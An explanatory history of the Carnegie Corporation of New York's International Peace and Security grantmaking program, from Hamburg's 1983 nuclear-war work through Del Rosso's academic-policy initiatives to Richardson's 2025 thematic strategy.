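# Carnegie Corporation of New York's International Peace and Security Program: Strategy and Leadership

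## What is the program, and how was it organised from 1983 to 2021?

Carnegie Corporation of New York, which has called itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation since June 2026, is a grantmaking foundation. Andrew Carnegie, the Scottish-born steel magnate, set it up in 1911 "to promote the advancement and diffusion of knowledge and understanding" and endowed it with $135 million. The endowment was $4.8 billion in September 2025, and the grants budget for fiscal 2026 was $221 million, according to the Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *Information for Media*. The staff study a problem, draw up a program and propose grants, which a board of trustees approves. Carnegie's letter of gift gave the trustees "full authority to change policy or causes hitherto aided", so the foundation, which began by building libraries, could later turn to the issue of nuclear war. He gave them less freedom over which countries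 could benefit. Grants must benefit the people of the United States, except that up to 7.4 percent may go to present or former members of the British Commonwealth, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Annual Report 2000* (2000).

People often confuse the foundation with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that Carnegie had founded in 1910 with $10 million. The Endowment's scholars write about foreign policy and sometimes go into government. Rose Gottemoeller, for example, ran its Moscow center from 2006 to 2008 and then became the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 arms treaty with Russia. The foundation instead employs program officers to make grants, and it has given the Endowment a good deal of money over the years.

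The foundation's old name was confusing. By 1911 Carnegie had already used words such as "endowment" and "trust" for his other institutions, so he called his largest gift a "corporation". *Carnegie Corporation of New York Changes Its Name* (Ford, 2026) announced the new name, "Andrew Carnegie Foundation", on 9 June 2026, the foundation's 115th anniversary. It explained that the foundation is not a corporation in the ordinary sense and that its grants reach far beyond New York. The legal entity is still Carnegie Corporation of New York, and the new name is an assumed name registered with New York State.

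The International Peace and Security program makes the foundation's grants on war, nuclear weapons and relations between the great powers. It took that name in the late 1990s, but the work began in 1983.

### Avoiding nuclear war

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Annual Report 1982* (1982) lists the foundation's interests as education and "certain aspects of public affairs". David Hamburg, a psychiatrist with a background in public health, became president at the end of that year and spent his first year looking for problems to work on. His staff wrote what he called "terrain maps" of four of them. Based on these maps, the trustees approved four new programs in the fall of 1983: three on science education, children and young adolescents, and developing countries, and a fourth named Avoiding Nuclear War.

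According to one of its own historical accounts, Carnegie Corporation of New York made a series of grants on atomic energy and nuclear weapons from the end of the Second World War through the 1960s, followed by a hiatus. The foundation's obituary of Hamburg, *David A. Hamburg, 1925–2019* (2019), therefore goes too far when it describes the superpower confrontation as an "entirely new focus". What was new in 1983 was a standing program with its own chair, the program officer Frederic Mosher. Growth in the foundation's assets helped to pay for it. Hamburg could budget about $20 million for all the foundation's grants in fiscal 1984, roughly $7 million more than the year before. Even so, the foundation had to cut back elsewhere, and it largely withdrew from higher education.

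Hamburg set out his reasoning in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Annual Report 1983* (1983). Each superpower deterred the other by threatening to retaliate. The threat was credible only if someone might really carry it out, so the arrangement that prevented nuclear war was also one of its likely causes. Hamburg saw no chance of abolishing the weapons or handing them to an international body in the foreseeable future. The margin for error was shrinking as warning times fell to a few minutes, and he worried that governments might leave the decision to launch to computers or to scattered field commanders.

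If the weapons were there to stay, the task was to reduce how often the two sides came close to using them. Hamburg called this crisis prevention and contrasted it with crisis management, which means making very hard decisions while surprised, frightened and short of sleep. Severe stress damages the thinking that such decisions need. The superpowers had come through crises over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East, but he did not think this guaranteed that they would come through the next one. He wanted the two governments to agree in advance on ways to avoid crises: to spring no nasty surprises, settle procedures for places where trouble was predictable, make their vital interests plain and keep their professionals talking. Hamburg (1996), in *A Perspective on Carnegie Corporation's Program 1983-1997*, later stressed that this could work without friendlier relations or smaller arsenals, as long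 as both governments could see that a second Cuban missile crisis would not be worth the risk.

The idea came from medicine. Hamburg called it "the prevention of rotten outcomes" and applied it to infants and teenagers as readily as to states. Research first identifies the risk factors for a bad outcome, then the steps that might counter them, then the institutions that can take those steps. The early grants followed this order closely. The first large ones went to research centers, which mapped the paths by which a nuclear war could begin. Studies of how to interrupt each path came next, with most attention to accidental and inadvertent war. Other grants paid for work on the effects of nuclear war and on the Soviet Union. The foundation also supported scientific studies of whether the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed missile shield, was feasible.

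Hamburg did not expect officials to seek out this research, so he used what he called "linkage" grants to bring scholars and officials together. The longest-running example is the Aspen Institute's program for Congress, under the former senator Dick Clark, which took members of both parties away for several days at a time to discuss a single international problem with independent experts. From 1985 the foundation also arranged meetings between its American grantees and Soviet scholars, several of whom advised Mikhail Gorbachev. These meetings may have contributed to Gorbachev's "new thinking" on foreign policy, but Hamburg said only that "there is reason to believe" they did, and he was judging his own work.

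### The research behind Nunn-Lugar

The foundation is proudest of its part in the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, sponsored the program. The research behind it was *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report on how Moscow's control over its arsenal might break down amid revolution, secession and civil chaos, letting weapons, material or know-how fall into dangerous hands. The report's principal author was Ashton Carter, who directed a Harvard center that the foundation supported. The foundation also paid the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to coordinate a Prevention of Proliferation task force, whose steering committee included Nunn, Lugar and William Perry, then at Stanford.

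The foundation's own accounts disagree about what led to the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012), a backgrounder on its nuclear grants, attributes the report to the Brookings task force and says that the report led to the act. Hamburg credits the report to Carter's center at Harvard and dates the task force grant to early 1992. If he is right about the grant, the task force came too late to inspire a 1991 law. He dates the Nunn-Lugar amendment to 1992, which would remove the conflict but is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. The most likely reading is that the Harvard report supplied the idea and the task force helped with what followed. The foundation funded the work in either case, but none of these accounts addresses whether Congress would have acted without its support.

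The later careers of the people involved are better evidence of influence. Perry became secretary of defense in 1994 and Carter an assistant secretary, so two of the foundation's experts were running the policy they had helped to design. Hamburg put the funding for this work at about $2 billion by the mid-1990s. In Project Sapphire, a 1994 operation, the United States removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 weapons. The foundation's grants budget for all subjects was then about $59 million a year, so even a small share of the credit for Nunn-Lugar would be a very large return on its grants.

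### From nuclear war to deadly conflict

The title Avoiding Nuclear War outlasted the Cold War by a few years. It was still a heading in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Annual Report* (1990). In 1994 the foundation renamed the program Preventing Deadly Conflict, with David Speedie as chair, and this time the contents moved with the label. The renamed program had four areas of work:

- the causes of ethnic, nationalist and religious wars, and the conditions that hold them back
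- nongovernmental organizations that try to prevent violence, by analysis, mediation or training
- democratic institutions in the former Soviet Union and in eastern and central Europe, as a peaceful way of handling disputes
- limits on the spread of advanced weapons that could make ethnic wars worse

Hamburg's description of the four does not use the word "nuclear". Nuclear proliferation was no longer a headline subject, but grants on it continued, and in 1999 Hamburg's successor wrote of continuing a "decade-long policy" on it.

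In the same year Hamburg set up the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict and co-chaired it with Cyrus Vance, a former secretary of state. It had sixteen members from several countries and an advisory council of thirty-six scholars and practitioners. It held forums in different regions and published papers before its final report in 1997, with two more years set aside to spread the findings. Its premise was again drawn from medicine, that trained people working from a body of knowledge might prevent mass violence as public health services prevent epidemics. The breadth of the final report became a problem for the next president, who had to decide how much of it the foundation could afford to follow up.

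The foundation grew much larger under Hamburg. Between 1983 and the mid-1990s, the number of grants rose from 85 a year to 343, and the grant budget rose from about $13 million to $59 million. Those totals cover the whole foundation, including its work on children, schools and developing countries.

### Gregorian's four programs

Vartan Gregorian, a former president of the New York Public Library, took over on 9 June 1997. He noted in *Some Preliminary Thoughts* (1997) that he was the first chief executive since 1923 to come from outside the foundation. He began with a full review, which included some twenty-six meetings with scholars, journalists, business leaders, other foundations and others. In July 1998 the trustees approved a new structure of three divisions: Education, International Affairs, and Democracy. These replaced Hamburg's three main programs, on children and education, on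 deadly conflict and on developing countries. The foundation would not yet say which grants would continue, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Carnegie Shuffles Grant-Making Units* (1998), and it turned away unsolicited proposals in the new areas until it had guidelines.

Grantmaking also slowed. In 1997–98, the last year of the old programs, the foundation made 164 grants and seven appropriations worth $35.9 million in all, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Annual Report 1998* (1998). That is well below Hamburg's $59 million, although the two figures may not treat the smallest grants alike. The lower total is consistent with a foundation waiting for a new direction.

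The board received the full plan in a report on 2 February 1999. Stephen Del Rosso, later the program's director, joined the staff that year. By the time of the report, International Affairs had split into International Peace and Security and International Development, turning the three divisions into four programs. *New Directions for Carnegie Corporation of New York* (Gregorian, 1999) divided peace and security into three parts.

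Nonproliferation of weapons of mass destruction continued the program's oldest line of work but addressed a different danger. Borrowing from Sam Nunn, Gregorian said the world had gone from high risk and high stability to low risk and low stability. The main fear was now that an impoverished Russia might lose control of warheads, uranium and plutonium, or that ageing command systems might fail, rather than that the Soviets would deliberately attack. The program would concentrate on secure storage and on command and control. It would also look beyond Russia, since India and Pakistan had just tested nuclear weapons, China was modernising its arsenal and North Korea had fired a missile over Japan. Gregorian planned a small number of grants to bring arms control experts together with specialists on Asia. The nonproliferation work also covered chemical and biological weapons.

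The second part covered Russia and the other post-Soviet states. Under Hamburg, the foundation had paid for a Harvard project, led by Graham Allison, that gave practical advice to people building democratic institutions in Russia. Gregorian had lost faith in this approach. Russia's privatisation had enriched a handful of insiders, most of its workers were not receiving their full wages on time, and he thought the country was "neither a major enemy nor a country we can fundamentally alter". The foundation would instead arrange for Russian business people, policymakers, senior officers and intellectuals to exchange experience with their counterparts abroad. It would also support American research on the region and the training of young American specialists.

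"New dimensions of security" was what remained of Preventing Deadly Conflict. Gregorian wrote that the foundation could not consider every recommendation from Hamburg's commission, and he picked four topics for the next two years.

- Resource scarcity meant water above all. In ten countries, most of them in Africa, more than half the population had no safe supply, and Gregorian thought that shared rivers could bring rivals together as well as set them fighting.
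- Self-determination concerned the clash between a people's claim to secede and the rule that borders are inviolable, as in Kosovo, Chechnya and Abkhazia. The grants were to look for arrangements that might reconcile the two.
- Peacebuilding covered the period after a ceasefire, when grievances, courts and economies all need repair at once. The foundation wanted recommendations that fitted particular conflicts.
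- Sanctions and incentives had a plain research gap behind them. The United States was imposing sanctions on more than seventy countries with little evidence about when they work, and the poorest people in the target country tend to suffer most.

Applicants could submit proposals on these topics only by invitation. The same rule applied to a separate initiative to help universities in the former Soviet Union, run jointly with the Education program and in cooperation with the MacArthur Foundation. The initiative was meant to support the social sciences and humanities, because Western governments had until then been concerned mostly with natural scientists. Gregorian added that the foundation would act "within the terms of the charter", referring to Carnegie's rule about where the money may go.

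The nuclear work continued and spread to new countries, and the work on Russia continued with more modest aims. The main reduction was in conflict prevention, which in 1994 had been the name of the entire program and by 1999 was one part of three, open by invitation and planned for two years. The new headings obscured this reduction, since "peace and security" sounds broader than "preventing deadly conflict".

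### The merger of 2007

In October 2007 the foundation put nearly all its grantmaking into two divisions, a National Program and an International Program. This date is consistent with the endowment figure in the announcement, about $3 billion on 30 September 2007, and with Gregorian's *Meeting the Challenges of the 21st Century* (2007), which laid out his vision for the next five years that same October. The May 2015 date on the announcement's web page (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2015) is the date of the page, not of the reorganisation.

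Gregorian told *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* that six separate priorities had left his staff in "internal silos", too isolated to discuss broad questions, and that he wanted grantees to hear one voice. The newspaper's *New Structure at Carnegie Is Designed to Respond to Emerging Issues* (2007) also reported that some observers thought old New York foundations were reorganising because the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, founded in 2000 and keen on efficiency, had made them look slow. A former Carnegie employee, who asked not to be named, described the message of such changes as "No, we're not dinosaurs." Gregorian denied any influence. "We don't follow trends," he said. "We set trends."

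The foundation ended two lines of international work, on biological weapons and on Russian higher education. Gregorian said that both had achieved the foundation's aims and that other funding was now available. He had a good argument on the universities, which Russia could fund from its ample oil revenue. He offered no comparable argument on biological weapons, at least in public, and the work of preventing their spread hardly seems to have been finished. A shortage of funds cannot have been the reason, because the foundation's assets had grown from $1.96 billion at the end of 2004 to about $3 billion, and it was raising its annual grants by some $20 million, to $125 million.

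The new International Program added two subjects. One was policy towards states at risk of collapse, which Deana Arsenian, the vice president who coordinated the program, listed alongside nuclear security and American engagement with the world. The other was an initiative on Islam, to make Americans more aware of the diversity of Muslim societies and of how the United States deals with them. The Islam initiative is the best case for the merger, since it concerned American Muslims as well as foreign countries and the two divisions ran it jointly. Neither subject was entirely new. The foundation's fellowships for individual scholars had concentrated on Islam for the previous four years, and the peacebuilding grants of 1999 were an obvious precursor to the work on collapsing states.

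The merger changed the 1999 plan for peace and security only slightly. Nonproliferation lost its biological work and became mainly nuclear. The work on relations with Russia and its neighbours took on what Arsenian called a more global scope, so in practice Russia no longer had its own part of the program. The nuclear work hardly changed. In 2004 the foundation had made its first grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that Sam Nunn founded with the broadcaster Ted Turner. It continued to support the group after the merger, giving it $3.5 million between 2008 and 2012.

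The 2008 grants also suggest that the program kept funding the same kinds of work after it came under a new parent. Carnegie Corporation of New York lists $400,300 that year for the Center for Strategic and International Studies and $400,000 for the Henry L. Stimson Center, both Washington think tanks, along with $280,000 for the Center for Policy Studies in Russia. All three grants are still labelled "International Peace and Security", though a few entries prove little by themselves.

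The new layer did change how the foundation presented itself. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Annual Report 2008* (2009) arranged the grants under the two divisions, and the *Annual Report 2009* (2009) introduced the International Program with a single statement of purpose that ranged from security challenges to the diversity of Islam. Gregorian kept this arrangement until he died in office in April 2021. Later additions, including the 2015 and 2019 competitions for research on new technologies, had to fit within it.

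## Who ran the program, and what did Stephen Del Rosso make of it?

Since the 2007 merger, responsibility for the program has run from the president to a vice president, then to a program director and the program officers. The vice president is responsible for the strategy of the whole International Program, which also funds higher education and research in Africa and had about $60 million a year for grants in 2024. The program director oversees the peace and security grants, and program officers manage subprograms such as nuclear security. The levels overlap because senior staff also manage grants themselves. Deana Arsenian ran the work on Russia and Eurasia while she was vice president. Her successor, Stephen Del Rosso, still handled China and several other subjects himself, according to *Stephen Del Rosso*, a profile by CNAS, the Washington think tank whose advisory board he sits on.

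Arsenian was vice president from 2007 until she retired at the end of 2024. She served under Gregorian and then under Louise Richardson, a scholar of terrorism who had headed the University of Oxford. Arsenian was born in Yerevan, grew up in Moscow and studied the Soviet Union at Columbia University before Hamburg recruited her, according to Columbia University Libraries' *Oral history interview with Deana Arsenian, 2012* (2012). She started in 1983 as a research assistant on Avoiding Nuclear War. She left in 1990 for a foreign policy center at Brown University and came back in 1997, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Deana Arsenian*. When she retired, she said she had dedicated herself to improving relations between the United States and Russia, and called this "clearly a work in progress". That understated how bad relations were, with the war in Ukraine in its third year.

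Carl Robichaud ran the nuclear security grants for much of her tenure. He was a program officer by the time of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014). Longview Philanthropy's *Carl Robichaud* credits him with leading the foundation's nuclear grantmaking "for more than a decade", which would put his start no later than mid-2011, since he moved to Longview, another grantmaker, in July 2021, according to The Org's *Carl Robichaud*, a directory entry. James McKeon took over the nuclear portfolio about three years later, in September 2024, coming from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a longstanding grantee. Sharon Weiner, who co-wrote a glossary of nuclear terms for the foundation's magazine in fall 2023, was on the staff for part of the time between them. Carnegie and Longview now both back the nuclear funders' consortium, for which McKeon spoke in Axios'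 *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025).

### Del Rosso's career and portfolio

Del Rosso joined the staff on 8 April 1999. The notice of his hiring, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Stephen J. Del Rosso Joins Carnegie Corporation* (2015), is dated May 2015 on the web, but it describes the struggle over Kosovo as happening "right now" and the end of 1999 as still to come. He had been an American diplomat for nine years, serving in the Dominican Republic and Costa Rica and on the staff of Secretary of State George Shultz. He had then worked at the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large foundation in Philadelphia, and at the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations. He was the first program officer Gregorian appointed, hired at the senior level to run "new dimensions of security", the successor to Hamburg's work on preventing conflict. The whole program then had a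 staff of four: Del Rosso, Arsenian, Patricia Nicholas and the chair, David Speedie.

Del Rosso later became program chair, then program director, then senior program director, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Stephen J. Del Rosso to Lead International Program* (2024), which does not date the promotions. He was program director by September 2014, when he published *Activating the Power of Ideas*, and senior program director by July 2023, the date of Carroll (2023), *Bridging the Gap*, a foundation-commissioned review of his work with universities. He became vice president on 1 January 2025 and left on 31 March 2026, so he headed the International Program for only 15 months of a 27-year career. He did most of what he is known for in more junior posts.

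His portfolio included China, peacebuilding in Africa, Track II diplomacy and, later, quantum technology. On China, the foundation paid for a fellowship at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution. In 2021 it also gave $1 million for postdoctoral researchers to an institute at the College of William & Mary. The institute's largest lab, AidData, tracks Chinese lending abroad. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, AidData's researchers briefed the US Treasury on whether China's loans to Russia were in dollars, which would expose them to American sanctions. Michael Tierney, a co-founder of AidData, told Carroll that the briefings directly affected American choices. His role means he is not a neutral source, but the claim is plausible because the question was precise and the data existed before anyone in government needed it.

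Del Rosso negotiated a partnership with Norway's foreign ministry on peacebuilding in Africa, after a similar one with Canada's International Development Research Centre, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Stephen J. Del Rosso to Step Down as Vice President* (2026). He also sat on the board of the Norwegian Peacebuilding Resource Centre, according to *Stephen J. Del Rosso*, a profile by CSDS, a research centre in Brussels. The African grant with the clearest results went to The Conversation Africa, a news site on which scholars write with help from professional editors. It received $1.3 million from 2018, about $400,000 of it from the peacebuilding budget. The site had published 626 articles on peace and security by 742 authors, 70 percent of whom lived and worked in Africa. Governments, companies or news organisations later asked nearly 16 percent of the authors to speak about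 their work.

Track II diplomacy means unofficial talks between experts or former officials of states in dispute. Del Rosso developed the foundation's support for such talks with Iran and North Korea, neither of which has normal diplomatic relations with the United States. The foundation repeatedly mentions this work in its announcements about him but gives no sums, organisers or results. Such talks depend on discretion, which may explain why these details are missing, but outsiders cannot judge the work without them.

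### The gap between universities and government

Del Rosso's particular focus was the academic-policy gap, the distance between university research on international relations and the needs of policymakers. As a diplomat, he had been unaware of the academic research relevant to his job. Later, he walked past the bookstalls at scholars' conventions and wondered where all those ideas were going.

Del Rosso thought scholars and officials were divided because they work at different speeds and for different rewards. Scholars take time over research, value nuance and get promoted for writing that other specialists cite, while officials need clear answers quickly and get ahead by persuading superiors. Many scholars shared his worry. In a 2011 survey cited in The American Interest's *Why Scholars and Policymakers Disagree* (2017), 85 percent of American international relations scholars thought the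 divide was at least as great as it had been twenty to thirty years earlier. That figure includes those who saw no change, though the magazine took it as a sign that the gap was widening.

Del Rosso still backed universities, partly because he thought professors were less likely than some think tank experts, including ones the foundation supported, to temper their opinions in the hope of a government job. Other foundations were moving from research to advocacy, but he wanted to make sure the message was right before spreading it. He conceded that academic ideas had also done harm, for example in the conduct of the Vietnam War, but believed they had done more good. As an example of slow success, he liked to cite Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma*, a 1944 study of race in the United States that the foundation had paid for. It had little effect for ten years, until the Supreme Court ruled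 against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

The Bridging the Gap subprogram grew out of a $350,000 grant in 2005 to the University of California, Berkeley, for a joint project with Duke University that included a workshop for graduate students. By mid-2023 the foundation had given $33.5 million to 18 institutions. Carroll's list of grants totals $31.8 million but omits at least one large grant, $1 million to The Conversation in 2016.

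The boldest attempt to change universities came in 2014. The foundation invited proposals from the 22 American members of an association of professional schools of international affairs. Most students at these schools go on to practical work, yet the schools hire and promote professors mainly for their scholarly publications. Del Rosso wanted to make new tenure rules a condition of the money. Nearly every dean he consulted told him that this went too far, so the foundation settled for favouring schools that counted policy work in promotions or extended tenure deadlines to allow for it. Five universities won about $1 million each:

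- Columbia, for a center on cyber policy
- Syracuse, for graduate work useful to both scholars and policymakers
- Tufts, for research on the legitimacy of governments in fragile states
- Denver, for research on how nonviolent groups outside government help to build peace
- Washington, for research on cybersecurity and the Arctic

All five projects later received more money. At Washington, about 20 students a year now write policy papers on cybersecurity, and one project documented Russian cyber operations in 85 countries. The Tufts team learned that second-tier officials, who draft briefing papers, were the most open to its findings because they can take some risks and decision-makers listen to them.

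The effect on tenure is harder to establish. Del Rosso said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Funder Aims to Address the Disconnect Between Research and Effective Policy* (2023) that most of the funded schools adjusted their rules. Carroll repeats the claim, attributing it to Del Rosso, but describes none of the changes. The two universities cited as examples of reform, Stanford and Duke, were not among the five funded schools. Most universities still classify public engagement as "service", which counts for little toward tenure.

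The training programs have better numbers. About 480 doctoral students and young professors have attended workshops run by the Bridging the Gap Project, which grew out of the Berkeley grant. In a 2021 survey, 84 percent of its alumni had done some policy work since attending, and a 2020 survey found 71 percent in tenured or tenure-track jobs. Evidently, policy work doesn't have to ruin an academic career. The surveys don't show whether the workshops led alumni to do policy work, since people who apply already want to do it.

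A second program, the International Policy Scholars Consortium and Network at Johns Hopkins University, received $2.8 million and trained more than 100 doctoral students. They study past decisions from the viewpoint of officials who did not yet know the outcome. In late 2021, two participants on the National Security Council staff, Alexander Bick and Rebecca Lissner, wrote a memo urging the government to plan for a Russian invasion of Ukraine. Bick then led a team that worked through scenarios from cyberattacks to full-scale war. This planning helped the United States and its allies freeze Russian assets quickly and place relief supplies in advance. Bick gives the network part of the credit, while the council's own report credits lessons from the chaotic withdrawal from Afghanistan.

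Del Rosso's test for such cases was "contribution, not attribution." He looked for traces of a grantee's ideas in a policy without claiming that they had caused it. The test fits how policy gets made, but a funder will rarely fail it. Robichaud described the same difficulty with nuclear grants in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Carl Robichaud* (2023).

### The 2019 debate

In May 2019 Del Rosso moderated a debate on whether political science was becoming irrelevant. The foundation had supported both speakers' work, and he called the event "a debate within the family". The transcript, published by Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs (2019), is the best short account of what people in the subprogram were arguing about.

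Michael Desch of the University of Notre Dame argued that political science was becoming less relevant. His department had gone from one required methods course to five in ten years, leaving doctoral students less room for everything else. In the discipline's leading journal, the share of articles offering policy recommendations had fallen as statistics and formal models spread. He said that rigour and relevance sometimes go together, but that departments tend to choose rigour when they conflict. In Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Cult of the Irrelevant*, Galen Jackson traces the argument of Desch's book to the "professionalization" of political science.

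Henry Farrell of George Washington University replied that Desch had treated two separate questions as one. Political scientists argue among themselves over statistics and case studies, he said, but outsiders care about whether they can understand the results. Farrell helped edit The Monkey Cage, a blog then hosted by *The Washington Post*, where editors cut jargon and kept articles under a thousand words. He said that statistical work edited this way interested readers as much as any other kind. More than 3,500 political scientists had written for the blog, and over 40 percent of contributors surveyed had later heard from people in the relevant policy community.

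Desch objected that these were scholars' reports of their own influence, and said the officials should be asked instead. His new survey of policymakers, then unpublished, had found academic blogs far less influential than outlets aimed at foreign policy professionals. Farrell replied that junior staff pass Monkey Cage articles up the hierarchy as *Washington Post* articles, so senior officials may not know they are reading a blog. This is plausible, but he had only anecdotes to support it. The survey, published in 2022, partly supported both men. Officials did seek out academic research and changed their views because of it, but its abstract and quantitative style made it hard to use in their daily work.

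They also disagreed about whether scholars should recommend specific policies. The Monkey Cage barred its authors from doing so, on the grounds that such choices involve values and most scholars do not know how government works. Del Rosso leaned the same way. He pointed out that democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies rarely fight one another, had been influential without offering specific recommendations. Desch thought this example supported his own view. Bruce Russett, a leading scholar of the theory, had objected to its use to justify invading Iraq, but as far as Desch could find, not until 2005, two years after the invasion.

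The share of the audience who agreed that political science was lapsing into irrelevance rose from 43 percent before the debate to 64 percent after it. Such a vote reflects how well the speakers argued as much as the state of the discipline. Still, the result went against the more hopeful account of what the foundation's money was achieving, and the foundation's own summary, *Is Political Science Actually Helping Policymakers?* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2019), omits it.

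### What can knowledge do?

Arsenian and Del Rosso each published an essay on this question in the fall 2023 issue of the foundation's magazine, which Richardson (2023) introduced in *Developing Knowledge for a More Secure World*. Arsenian was the more doubtful. The United States invaded Iraq on a false assumption about Iraq's weapons, and Russia invaded Ukraine on a false assumption about Ukraine's will to resist. Both cases suggest that better knowledge might prevent wars. But she also asked what knowledge is worth when people dispute plain facts and choose sources that agree with them. She concluded that knowledge was essential but insufficient. Del Rosso's essay, first posted in July as Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Scholarship Can Inform Foreign Policy for Better Outcomes* (2023), starts from the belief that good policy depends on good ideas, then discusses how to get those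 ideas to officials.

George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the experts the foundation had consulted for the same issue, raised a sharper objection. He wrote that American foreign policy suffers less from a lack of knowledge than from politicians who would rather defeat their opponents than use it. If he is right, training scholars to write clearly will not help much.

Most of those who have assessed Bridging the Gap have a stake in it. The foundation commissioned Carroll's review, which drew heavily on interviews with grantees and alumni. Francis Gavin, who co-founded the network at Johns Hopkins, declared success in *The Gap Has Been Bridged!* (2022), citing the many professors in the Biden administration and calling Del Rosso one of the "unsung heroes". The number of appointees is weak evidence, since it can change with the next election. Gavin also reported, and did not dismiss,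 Harvard scholar Stephen Walt's view that closeness to power would compromise the academics. The leaders of the Bridging the Gap Project were more cautious, writing in *Bridging the Gap in a Changing World* that the gaps persist (Tama, Barma and colleagues, 2023).

The most searching criticism came from a political science blog, Duck of Minerva. *Bridging the Gap to Nowhere* (2023) argues that academics designed these efforts to connect scholarship with policy for themselves and asked little of government officials. In its view, many officials distrust systematic methods altogether and regard diplomacy as an art, so a professor who takes a government post and then behaves like any other appointee changes nothing. It proposes pressing governments to test their policies, keep what works and open their reasoning to something like peer review. The criticism concerns a choice that Del Rosso made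 knowingly. He had told the audience in 2019 that, with a few exceptions, the foundation had not worked on the demand for ideas within government.

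## What has changed under Louise Richardson?

Louise Richardson became president in January 2023, after almost ten years as a trustee. She grew up in Ireland, taught political science at Harvard for twenty years and wrote several books on terrorism. She then ran the universities of St Andrews and Oxford, according to the Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *Dame Louise Richardson*.

When the trustees chose Richardson in November 2021, observers expected continuity. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Carnegie’s New Leader Expected to Maintain Status Quo but Add Spark* (2021), the Princeton historian Stanley Katz called her an "extremely conventional choice". Ellen Condliffe Lagemann of New York University largely agreed, but thought it healthy for Carnegie to differ from foundations such as Ford, which had picked leaders committed to social justice. Richardson declined to name any changes. Katz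 also thought it a "terrible idea" that she would stay at Oxford until 2023. Thomas Kean, who chaired the trustees and was helping to run the foundation in the meantime, replied that a year or two didn't matter to them "if you get the best".

### Polarization as the goal

Richardson's first large change was to make political polarization the "lens" for all of the foundation's grantmaking. In an interview for *The Latest in a Life of Firsts* (Matthiessen, 2024), she said that she would keep the foundation's commitment to peace, education and democracy. After fourteen years in Britain, she was shocked by how fast Americans had grown apart. She thought the BBC and the National Health Service had helped to hold Britain together during the pandemic, and saw no equivalent in the United States. The foundation also began to ask whether its own grants were making polarization worse. Its first commitments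 under the new approach were domestic: research fellowships for 30 academics a year, $1.5 million for civics education and $3 million for national service.

Peace fits this goal less well than education or democracy does. When Richardson promoted Del Rosso in September 2024, she spoke of "the political polarization that undermines foreign policy decisions" and damages the country's standing abroad. Other governments have less reason to trust an American commitment if the next administration may drop it. Some grants serve both purposes, such as the $975,000 for the Partnership for a Secure America, which brings together congressional staff from both parties. Hamburg's program paid for similar meetings of members of Congress in the 1980s.

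Migration connects the two in the other direction. Wars drive people from their homes, and their arrival elsewhere feeds populist politics, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025). But migration is also among the most divisive subjects a foundation could choose, so grants on it are the most likely to fail Richardson's own test. Much of the remaining peace work has only a faint connection to polarization. Talks between American and Chinese experts about Taiwan may help to prevent a war, but they will do little to reconcile Republicans and Democrats. Applicants in 2025 did not have to answer a question about polarization, which suggests that reducing it is a goal for the foundation as a whole rather than a condition for each peace grant.

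### From places to themes

Richardson inherited a program with five lines of work, which Carnegie Corporation of New York still listed on its website in April 2024. Nuclear security aimed to prevent the spread or use of nuclear weapons. Global dynamics covered relations among the major powers, mainly in Europe and Asia. The work on the Arab region supported scholars there and in the United States. Peacebuilding in Africa was a joint effort with the foundation's program for African universities. The fifth line was Del Rosso's effort to connect academics with policymakers.

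In 2025 the foundation advertised for a director to help prepare a "refreshed" strategy. The advertisement, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Program Director, Peace & Security*, still emphasised "regional challenges" and American foreign policy, and migration did not appear in it. On 24 October 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) announced the result, "Advancing Peace in an Evolving World", which has three areas:

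- Preventing and managing conflict covers efforts that contribute directly to resolving current or emerging conflicts. Regional flashpoints, new technologies and "strategic threats" get special attention.
- Movements of people covers the effects of migration and of displacement within countries on security, politics, economies and societies. The foundation wants practical responses that draw on local knowledge.
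- Non-state actors covers groups other than national governments that influence war, peace or the way people are governed. Militias and traffickers belong here, and so do companies, charities and social movements. The foundation wants to counter the harmful ones and make use of the helpful ones.

The first area revives an old priority, since the Corporation named the whole program after conflict prevention in 1994. The third area excludes little; even city governments counted as non-state actors in the 2025 call.

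In a March 2026 letter published in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Annual Report FY2024–2025* (2025), Richardson wrote that the foundation had moved "away from a country focus to an emphasis on themes" because its mandate was to advance peace and it had decided to examine some of the impediments. The call for proposals gives a fuller justification, noting that more than 123 million people were displaced by the end of 2024 and that armed groups and traffickers were making their situation worse. A subprogram for a single region can address only part of such a problem.

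The case for regional work is that expertise on a country takes years to build and is hard to replace. For example, American study of the Russian military lapsed after the Cold War, and the foundation later paid the research organisation CNA to help revive it. Richardson also writes in her letter that fewer foundations now support work on international security, so if Carnegie leaves a field, another funder may not replace it.

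### What became of the regional grants

The annual report covers grants from the year before the announcement, when the foundation was already closing some lines of work. It made ten substantial grants on Russia and its neighbors, totaling about $4.9 million. Three of them, totaling $1.8 million, were final grants to Harvard's Russia Matters website, to a teaching program at Tufts and to the Kennan Institute, a research center in Washington. On the Arab region, the foundation made a final grant of $630,000 to the Project on Middle East Political Science, a network of scholars that it called "a central pillar" of its strategy there.

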